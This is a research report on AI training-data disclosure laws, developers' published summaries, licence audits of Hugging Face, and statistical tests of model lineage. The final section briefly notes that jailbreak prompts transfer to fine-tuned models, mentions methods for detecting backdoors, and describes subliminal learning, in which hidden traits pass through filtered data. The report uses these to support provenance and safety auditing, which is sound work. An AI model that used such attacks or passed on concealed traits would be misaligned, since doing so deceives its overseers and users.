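The strictest option would copy the Uyghur law and presume that a developer used a work unless the developer could prove otherwise. French senators proposed such a presumption for copyright suits in December 2025. The presumption would favor developers that keep complete records, because vague answers would no longer protect anyone. It would also be very difficult for companies that build on other people's models. In KPMG's survey, 68% of companies checked only their direct suppliers or one step beyond. Similarly, the letters company could prove nothing about the base model's data. Lawmakers would therefore need to limit the presumption to upstream developers, or let a downstream developer rely on an audited statement from the company that trained the base model.

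## What AI developers have published under the new laws

California and the EU require AI developers to describe their training data in writing, but no developer yet has to prove where the data came from. The first statements in California were very general. In Europe, Google and OpenAI published the required summaries for some models more than seven months late.

### The first California statements

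OpenAI complied with AB 2013 by posting its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a page of fewer than 300 words that covers all its systems. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company published for the EU in September. That document is seven pages long and covers one model.

| AB 2013 category | California statement | EU summary |
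|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Broad kinds of source, no names | Common Crawl; other sources by kind |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps systems understand language and the world | Broad coverage for a model that produces text |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Types of data | Text, image, audio, audiovisual | The same, with a short description of each |
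| Copyright or public domain | May include both | No direct answer |
| Bought or licensed | Access through third-party partners | "Other" for commercial licences, "Yes" for other private datasets |
| Personal information | May include some | Filters reduce it |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include some | No direct answer |
| Cleaning and processing | Unspecified techniques | Filters for quality, opt-outs, piracy sites and illegal content |
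| Period of collection | From about 2018, continuing | March 2013 to May 2026 for crawled pages |
| First use | 2021 | No direct answer |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models |

OpenAI's California page touches on every category, but much of it would be true of any large developer. The vaguest line is "We use a variety of techniques to process our datasets." One of the most specific is "We first used our datasets for systems development in 2021," but OpenAI published GPT-3, which was trained partly on Common Crawl, in 2020. The date presumably refers only to the systems the statute covers, those released since 2022.

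The two documents also give different starting dates for data collection. The crawled pages in the EU summary go back to March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed and ten years before it announced GPTBot, the only crawler it names in the summary. OpenAI may be counting pages that someone else saved earlier, but readers cannot tell who saved them.

OpenAI named more sources of training data in its EU disclosure than in its California one, largely because the EU asks for them in its template. It named Common Crawl, its own crawler and three GPT models that generated synthetic data. The names of the three GPT models are the most useful facts in either document for tracing a model's lineage.

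Other developers' disclosures in California were similarly general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, described its data broadly without detailing particular datasets. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI listed broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the statute's categories one by one, which makes it easier to check. But under sources and owners, the company mentions "synthetic distilled data" without naming the model that produced it.

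Anthropic had already published this kind of description voluntarily. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the document that accompanied Claude 4 in 2025, which lists public web pages, private data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. The document also describes Anthropic's crawler. If Anthropic's California statement is as general as PYMNTS reports, readers of the earlier document would have learned little from the new one.

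The early statements may also set a low standard for other developers. Goodwin thinks many developers were waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and will probably base their own statements on those companies' statements.

### Five European summaries

In January 2026, five months after the EU began requiring training-data summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues tried to find every one that had been published. They used search engines and AI search tools, then looked by hand through model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries from any of them. They then used an index of open-source models to look for others. In total, they found four summaries and a Microsoft file that closely resembled one.

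| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (93%) | A+ (97%) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ (87%) | A (95%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ (83%) | B+ (86%) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | B+ (88%) | C+ (71%) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D (33%) | F (25%) |

To produce these grades, the researchers split the template into 242 questions, or metrics, with separate ones for whether the developer had given its name and its contact details. An evaluator scored each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), weighted the score by the question's importance, and averaged the results within each section. A second person checked the scores. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade covers how easily readers can find and understand the document.

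The overall scores do not quite match the published section scores. For example, Apertus's overall score is 93%, but its eight transparency scores average 95%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but Phi-4 is far below the rest on any calculation. In its file, Microsoft's answer to the template's question about scraped data includes the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." However, Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish an official summary and may not have intended the file as one.

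A developer could earn a high grade by filling in the form well without revealing much. Bria trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail, so it could score 100% on several sections without naming any picture's owner. The evaluators also had no access to developers' training files, so they could not check whether the answers were true.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that if small teams can publish a summary, well-funded companies can too. This is a good answer to complaints about cost, but a weaker one to concerns about legal risk, because an open project has often already described most of its data and may have less to fear from rightsholders.

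SpeakLeash, a Polish open project, also used the template's lineage field as intended. Its summary describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so a company that builds on Bielik can see which model it came from. Hugging Face made SmolLM3 by modifying an earlier model too, but gave no details of that model.

### The weeks before enforcement

Large developers began publishing summaries as August 2, 2026 approached, the date the AI Office gained its powers. The table compares when four summaries were first published with when the models were released.

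| Model | Model released | Summary dated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | July 2, 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | July 30, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 23, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 2, 2026 |

The dates come from Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra summary. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary one day before its GPT-5.2 summary.

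Before then, the companies had offered a paragraph or two in other documents. The think tank Open Future quotes the text for Gemini 3 Pro in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* and complains that major providers were not meeting even a standard it considers diluted. Kieran Maynard noted in an earlier count that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the template. Maynard attributes the gap between developers mainly to the extra two years the law allows for older models. But the extra time cannot explain the delays for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which both came out after the duty began.

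The threat of enforcement is the most likely reason for the July summaries. Only the AI Office's power to punish had changed since the previous summer; the duty and the template were the same. OpenAI had the summary for GPT-6 Astra ready a day before the model's release, so it seems to have made preparing a summary part of launching a model.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which includes two of the researchers behind the January grades, has continued to grade summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* shows how much the number of published summaries had grown since January. Chinese developers have also used the template. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Several ByteDance models have a C for transparency, and Midjourney, an American image company,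 has a D. The lab was still evaluating another 16 summaries, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5.

AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for the main internet domains. Some developers, including Mistral, did not identify their crawler, so a site owner would not know which one to block. The lab mentions Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. Anthropic's summary does not include any information about which domains the company scraped.

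In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI entered types of website, such as "community and general-interest sites, and region-specific portals," in the box for domain names. This is the document's clearest defect, and the AI Office could confirm it without seeing any training data.

Naming Common Crawl does not help much either, because it regularly publishes new snapshots of the web. Unless the developer says which snapshots it used, nobody can look up the pages it took from them. The blogger from the earlier example could find her site in Common Crawl's archive and still not know whether OpenAI had trained on that copy.

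### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions, but she did not name them.

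A developer could therefore stay off that list with a badly completed summary if it had replied to the informal questions. Developers now have a fairly strong incentive to publish something, but no incentive yet to fill in the awkward parts. OpenAI published the Astra summary, which listed no domains, nine days after the requests went out.

The Commission can fine a company for not responding to a request, but only after sending a second one. It can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

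No fine over a training-data summary had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a company and hear its defence, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of leniency. But safety may be taking priority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

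In California, the main dispute is over whether the state may require these statements. xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to publish trade secrets, which takes its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague.

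The free-speech claim depends largely on how strictly a court tests the law. Popular AI explains that xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. California says the statements are plain facts about a product, which would subject the law to a much easier test. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal treated the statements as likely commercial speech, applied an intermediate test, and refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

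xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because the company was not specific enough. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the court found that xAI had provided no proof of unique datasets, specific sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy. A developer making this claim is in an awkward position, since it has to describe its secret in enough detail to persuade a judge. xAI has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

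The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28. It is deciding only whether to block enforcement while the case continues, so its ruling would not settle the constitutional questions.

xAI has some reason for hope. In 2024 the same court sided with X, another of Elon Musk's companies, against a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Those reports touched on contested opinions, however, whereas the date on which a developer collected a dataset is a fact.

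In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) warn that a victory for xAI would give companies a way to attack other AI transparency laws, including safety-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. They filed a brief supporting AB 2013 and compare its requirements to an ingredient label. The statements published so far are less specific than that. OpenAI's page, for example, describes its training data only in very general terms.

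California's defence of the law could also weaken it. The state's lawyers say that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. If the court upholds the law for that reason, developers can cite that argument whenever the state asks for more detail. Attorney General Bonta also shares the sponsor's hope that consumers will use the information to choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), but the statements from OpenAI and xAI list much the same broad groups of data.

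### Openness before the laws

Developers appear to have become less open shortly before the two laws could have much effect. Researchers at Stanford publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. Orr cites the index's finding that training data composition is among the things developers disclose least.

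The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions, adding new ones about how developers acquire data, and scored several companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. If ten returning companies had kept an average of 58 and three newcomers had averaged 20, the overall average would have dropped to 49 without any company becoming more secretive. But Meta and Mistral, which were scored in both years, each lost many points, so the newcomers probably don't explain the whole drop.

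The December 2025 index is most useful as a baseline, because it came out before AB 2013 took effect and about eight months before the AI Office gained its powers. The next edition could show whether developers are disclosing more, if the researchers keep enough of the same questions. Like the Dublin grades, the index measures what companies say, so a developer can earn a point for describing its crawler without anyone checking how the crawler behaves.

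### Why developers disclose so little

Blankvoort and colleagues presume that the big developers were exploiting a "legal gray area" while the Commission had no power to act. This explanation fits the dates of the July summaries well and accounts for missing documents, but it doesn't explain the vague answers companies gave in some boxes when they did publish.

Copyright risk better explains the vague disclosures. Orr argues that lawsuits have given developers a reason to be opaque about their datasets, and a publisher would want the missing domain names before suing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers not to go further by making developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in a training dataset.

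Developers may also be hiding their sources from competitors, as xAI says it is. A list of domains would help both rivals and rightsholders, so its absence does not show which of them a developer is more worried about. OpenAI's EU summary is better evidence, because it ticks neither "Yes" nor "No" when asked about commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, although OpenAI has announced contracts with news organisations such as the Associated Press. A rival would learn almost nothing from a "Yes", but a rightsholder might be able to use it, because American courts consider whether a market for licences exists when they decide whether a use is fair. OpenAI may therefore have been more worried about rightsholders, but this is only an inference, and OpenAI's own explanation is that its partnerships are broader than licences.

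Orr objects more fundamentally that the laws require developers to disclose the wrong facts. A description of a dataset's contents does not explain why the developer included them or how to contest that decision. Research that Orr cites found that the way a crawler chooses pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Even a complete list of domains would not reveal how the crawler chose pages. Orr adds that people usually write documentation after the dataset is made, and describe a series of improvised decisions as an orderly process.

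This is convincing for researchers who want to know why a model serves some groups badly. Someone studying why a chatbot handles Silesian badly, for instance, would want to know whether the developer looked for Silesian text and found too little, or filtered it out as low quality. SpeakLeash gave a little of this information in an optional box, where it described the purpose of Bielik's data and its regional and linguistic make-up, including pages from the Silesian Wikipedia.

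But the blogger wants to know whether her posts are in the dataset, and the developer's reasoning would not tell her. Reasons are also harder to verify than contents. An inspector who finds a website in the training files still cannot easily tell whether the developer has given the real reason for including it. Reasons written after the fact would have the same weakness that Orr sees in current documentation. A useful duty would require developers to record decisions as they made them, but few would want to publish such records while rightsholders are suing them.

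### Whether anyone changed their training data

None of these documents shows that a developer trained a model differently because of either law. A company could add or delete a collection of pirated books and still report "publicly available data" in two successive years. Its grade could also rise from a D to a B just because it filled in more of the form.

The best clue so far is in the GPT-6 Astra summary, where OpenAI says it filtered out websites recognised as persistently infringing copyright, using a US government list of piracy markets as a signal. It also says that when publishers opt out of its own crawler, it takes steps to apply those opt-outs to public web datasets, a category that includes Common Crawl. If it does this thoroughly, it has partly closed the loophole that lets a developer obtain opted-out pages through someone else's crawler.

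The piracy filter closely resembles a commitment in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, so European rules may have influenced it. But OpenAI does not say when it began filtering, and it could have started years earlier because of lawsuits. Even if European rules did prompt the filter, the cause may have been the code's copyright commitment rather than the duty to publish a summary.

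Successive lists of scraped domains would be better evidence, but no developer has yet published even one. If a news site appeared in a developer's list for one model but not the next, researchers could investigate whether the developer had stopped using it. They could also compare sites that had opted out with sites that had not.

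## Audits and tests of model and dataset lineage

Most public information about which models descend from which comes from Hugging Face, where uploaders can name a base model and training datasets but do not have to. Researchers have audited these records and found many missing or wrong. They have also developed tests that compare models directly and can expose false claims about ancestry. Tests of what data a model was trained on are much weaker.

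### Licences on datasets

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), the first large audit, traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, an annotator looked for the licence that the creator had given to the data, ignoring any licence for accompanying code. The team then compared that licence with the one shown on the sites where developers find the dataset.

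More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% allowed a different category of use from the creator's own licence, often a more permissive one. A dataset released only for academic research might therefore appear to be free for commercial use. The team cut the unspecified share from 72% to 30% by searching papers and project pages, so in many cases the information existed but nobody had copied it to the hosting sites.

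The audit accepted creators' own statements about licensing. If someone scraped a recipe site and released the data under a permissive licence, the audit would treat that licence as correct even if the recipe writers had never agreed to it.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models labelled with licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone reuse a work if copies include the licence text and the copyright notice. About 96% of these datasets and models lacked the text. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the software projects that used them.

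Notices also tended to disappear along the chain. When a dataset had both documents, only 28% of the models trained on it kept its notice, and fewer than 6% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model. Somebody who labels a dataset "MIT" but forgets to upload the licence file probably meant to allow reuse, so the legal risk may be modest. Losing the notice matters more for provenance, because the notice identifies who made the dataset.

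The same audit shows how seldom developers name the data their models were trained on. It began with 152,246 models, which were those with at least one "like" and their recorded ancestors. The audit could link only 39,942 of them (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets named only for an ancestor.

### Nearly two million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the recorded family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. About 67% had a model card, more than the 44.2% in the earlier survey, but the median card was only 238 words. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derivative models have cards that mention automatic generation.

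Licences changed in 15% of the 320,065 parent-child links, usually from a company's own restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When developers change it, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Some family trees run to nearly 40 generations. If each link had an independent 15% chance of a change, 44% of fifth-generation descendants would have kept the original licence throughout.

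These figures cover only relationships that uploaders recorded. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% document no parent. Developers trained some of those models from scratch, so the share that fail to document an existing parent must be lower.

The ordinary text on a model card sometimes identifies the base model when the structured metadata does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a simple program that looked for model names in cards whose structured metadata had been removed. It found the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. But somebody had recorded the base model in all of those cases, so the method would probably do worse on models whose developers had said nothing about it.

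Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences into 136,375 software projects. They counted a conflict when the later licence was incompatible with the earlier one, and the count depended heavily on whose compatibility rules they used.

| Link | Their rules, which cover AI licences | EU rules | Rules from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
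| Model to software project | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

They argue that the older rules miss restrictions found only in AI licences, such as bans on particular uses. That is a fair point, but 85% of the conflicts in the second row arise when a project with a permissive licence uses a model with an AI-specific one. Many such projects contain only code that downloads the model when it runs. It is debatable whether they must carry the model's terms, so 35.5% is best treated as a high estimate. The first row is more reliable, because two of the three sets of rules give similar results.

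### How one bad entry spreads

In the 2025 map of Hugging Face, one of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants. Eighteen were its children, and only two of those had children of their own. If the developer of the one with more descendants had left the parent field blank, its whole branch would have looked like a separate family. If IBM then announced a security flaw in the original model, people using models from that branch would have had no reason to think it affected them.

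A false entry can spread even if everyone after the first person is honest. Suppose someone uploads a collection of tenancy rulings that its creator released for non-commercial use, and labels it with the MIT license, which allows commercial use. A developer fine-tunes a model on it and applies the same label in good faith. Ten others build on that model, and the letters company picks one of the ten. If somebody later corrects the dataset's page, the models' pages stay wrong because nothing links the correction to them. An AI bill of materials would repeat the mistake if each developer copied the previous one's entries.

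The company could not fix the problem by changing its own licence. Jewitt, Li and colleagues point out that a model trained on non-commercial data still has the licence conflict when it is used in an application, so the application's developer has to choose a different model.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so they remain similar to those of the original model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this similarity. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random weights. The tester needs both models' weights but none of the training data.

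The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, small components that each respond to some pattern in the input. This order is arbitrary, since a developer could swap unit 12 with unit 3,000, along with their connections, and the model would give exactly the same answers. If two models were trained separately from the start, there is no reason for unit 12 in one to resemble unit 12 in the other. Unit 12 in a child model does resemble unit 12 in its parent, because fine-tuning began with the parent's units in the parent's order.

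In the simplest version, the tester measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one model's units 99 times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the real order gives a closer match than every shuffle, the p-value is 1 in 100, which is the chance of such a result if the models were unrelated. A faster version, which can produce far smaller p-values, pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions.

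The researchers ran the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The faster version identified all 69, with p-values too small for the computer's number format. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2 itself. The test also correctly classified as unrelated two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

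A developer who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It still detected the relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the first version, it has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were consistent with one.

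Neither version of the test detects distillation. If a developer trains a model from scratch on the answers of a competitor's model, the new model has its own random initialization, so the null hypothesis is true.

Bin Adil and Aamir have turned published weight comparisons into a tool anyone can use. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with 37 base models, all in about two minutes. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 that had one to find, and it falsely linked none of 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model.

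At two minutes per repository, one computer would need 11 years to check all 2.9 million, but a hundred would need only 40 days. Hugging Face could therefore check uploads routinely. The evidence on accuracy is still thin, because even a tool that wrongly linked almost 3% of unrelated pairs would have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 107 independent trials. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship, and the tool reports uncertainty when the evidence is ambiguous.

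### Comparing outputs

Developers of closed models do not release weights, so outsiders have to test lineage from the models' outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same short random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They record the first token each model produces and count how often the suspect's token matches each other model's. They conclude that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it matches that model more often than it matches every control, by a statistically significant margin.

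Suppose the suspect model's output matches the possible parent's on 48% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control's on 40%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is more than six standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

That calculation rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but it does not prove that one model was derived from another, since two models may agree because their developers trained them on similar data. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts helped the test find more derived models, but it also picked up slight similarities between unrelated models.

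The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on another, which included specialised models for medicine and code. An unrelated coding model can appear closely related if all the controls are general chatbots.

Zhu and colleagues found that outputs can mislead about a model's lineage. Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2 but trained the first Llama separately. Yet Llama 2's outputs were closer to the first Llama's than to CodeLlama's.

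### Traces of training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of a model's training data. A model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, and a fine-tune inherits this pattern from its parent. Because developers usually shuffle their training data, unrelated models cannot share the pattern by coincidence.

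The parent's developer takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether texts from later in the parent's training get higher probabilities. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the parent's training run. Since the training order was random, an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with it, even if its developer used the same texts.

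The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it detectable. The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of texts, so a correlation of 0.01 over a million texts is about ten standard errors from zero.

The test gave a p-value of at most one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tunes examined. The three fine-tunes with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so developers who escape detection this way may end up with a poor model. In one case, the test could still detect the pattern after 2.3 trillion tokens of continued training, though it needed far more queries.

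The test's weakness is that outsiders can run it only if the developer discloses some of the parent model's training order, and many developers do not even name their datasets. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of a harmless subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. That would reveal little to rivals or rightsholders, and a disclosure law could require it.

The test also found an apparent error in the documentation of a well-known open model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes one of its Pythia models as trained on a version of its dataset with duplicates removed, but the model's memory matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10^-60). Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so some may have drawn conclusions about the wrong dataset.

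| Test | Access to the suspect model | Null hypothesis | Accuracy | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Separate random starts | Found all 69 related pairs | Worked after 750 billion tokens |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Agrees no more with the parent than with a control | 90–95% of reports correct, 80–90% of derived models found | Heavy changes can hide the link |
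| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities or answers | Independent of the parent's training run | p at most 10^-8 in all but six of 40-odd cases | Worked after 2.3 trillion tokens, with more queries |

A regulator may need to know which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers this from the fine-tuning data each model appears to have learned. If one model has learned medical questions and another has learned both medical and legal ones, the first is more likely to be the parent. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing in a family of seven models. But it needed the actual fine-tuning examples to do so well, and it assumes that the tester has every model in the family.

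*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs detailed scores from the possible parent model but only ordinary text from the suspect model, which suits a customer checking an online chatbot. The test assumes the chatbot's operator is not trying to evade detection.

Unravelling requires that buyers can verify sellers' claims. Buyers can increasingly verify the ancestry of open-weight models, so a developer that hides its base model risks being found out. That should encourage developers to name their base models honestly, although nobody seems to have measured whether it has.

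### A base-rate example

A test that performs well on a benchmark can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 models whose developers say they trained them from scratch, and 100 of them are really fine-tunes. The test finds 85% of the fine-tunes and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. It flags 85 fine-tunes and 495 models that were trained from scratch, so only about 15% of the flagged models are fine-tunes.

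If π is the share of models that are fine-tunes, r is the share of fine-tunes that the test detects, and f is the share of other models that it wrongly flags, then the share of accusations that are correct is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). The table keeps r at 85% and f at 5%.

| Share that are fine-tunes | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
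| 72% | 6,120 | 140 | 98% |
| 10% | 850 | 450 | 65% |
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% |

The first row matches the larger benchmark that Nikolić and colleagues used, in which 383 of 531 models descended from another model. Their 90–95% would therefore not hold in a repository where hidden fine-tunes were rare.

A regulator could screen models with the cheap test, then ask for the weights of all 580 that it flags. Testing those weights with a p-value threshold of one in a million would produce, on average, far fewer than one false accusation among the 495 models flagged wrongly. This works only if the law lets the regulator see the weights.

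### Checking what a model learned from

The usual way to check whether a developer trained on the blogger's posts is membership inference, which looks for signs that a particular text was in a model's training data. Lineage tests do not answer this question. The simplest sign is that the model predicts the text unusually well. But any model can predict a pancake recipe well, so the tester has to compare the result with the model's predictions on similar texts that it was not trained on.

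Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that tests of whether a large model was trained on a given text barely beat random guessing in most settings. Large models see most texts only once or a few times, and texts inside and outside the training data overlap heavily. Shen and colleagues add that a model can sometimes produce a passage word for word that was not in its training data, so an exact quotation does not always prove that the model was trained on the passage.

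The blogger could compare how well the model predicts 300 of her published posts with how well it predicts 300 similar drafts that she never put online, though few bloggers have that many drafts. A consistent difference would be stronger evidence than any result from a single post. The drafts have to stay private, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note about this kind of test, because a developer that trained on them too would remove the difference.

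She could also plant a marker text. Before publishing, she generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random and adds it to her site. Later she measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000. If the training data didn't include her site or a copy of it, her sentence has a one-in-1,000 chance of ranking first. The test therefore has a known false-positive rate, and she needs no information about the rest of the training data.

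Models do not readily memorize a single sentence. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could detect, though far from perfectly, that the model had been trained on long sequences repeated 1,000 times, but they could not detect medium-length ones repeated 100 times. A developer that removes duplicates would delete most of the repetitions. The method also does not help with text already published without such sequences.

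A cooperative developer can offer much better evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data". The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives an auditor those copies, the training code and the data in the order it was used. The auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training for each, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. The auditor can also check that each copy is briefly better at predicting the texts it has just seen, which helps to catch a developer that lists data it did not use. The auditor needs confidential access, and the developer has to prepare before training begins.

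### Why a complete list is hard to prove

One convincing test result can prove that a model learned from a particular novel, but proving that a list of sources is complete requires ruling out every text not on the list. A negative result from a weak test is little evidence that a text wasn't used, because the test would also come back negative for most texts the model did learn from.

Repeating parts of the training run avoids this problem by directly checking what data went in. The chance of detecting undeclared data depends on how much of the run used it. If the developer used an undeclared dataset in 5% of the training intervals, and the auditor repeats 60 intervals chosen at random, the chance of missing all the affected ones is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If the developer used a small pirated library in only 0.1% of the intervals, the chance of missing it is 0.999^60, or about 94%.

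Small, valuable collections are the hardest to detect, and they are often the ones rightsholders care about most. An auditor could have a better chance of finding them by searching the files for particular works, but only if the developer has handed over all the files. Verifying a training run also leaves earlier steps unchecked. If the declared data includes text that another model wrote, the audit shows that the developer used that text, but not what the other model was trained on.

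Under disclosure laws, falsely naming a dataset is therefore riskier than leaving one out, so a developer that wants to hide something has good reason to do so by omission.

### Whether accurate provenance would reveal hazards

Some weaknesses pass from a base model to the models fine-tuned from it. Research cited by Ogawa and colleagues found that prompts designed to make a base model misbehave work better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed for unrelated models. A company that knows its assistant's base model can test the assistant against attacks known to work on that model. Ogawa and colleagues also cite a method for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) that works less well without the base model's weights.

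Models can also pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain sequence and used the rest to fine-tune a "student" that had started as a copy of the same model as the teacher. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

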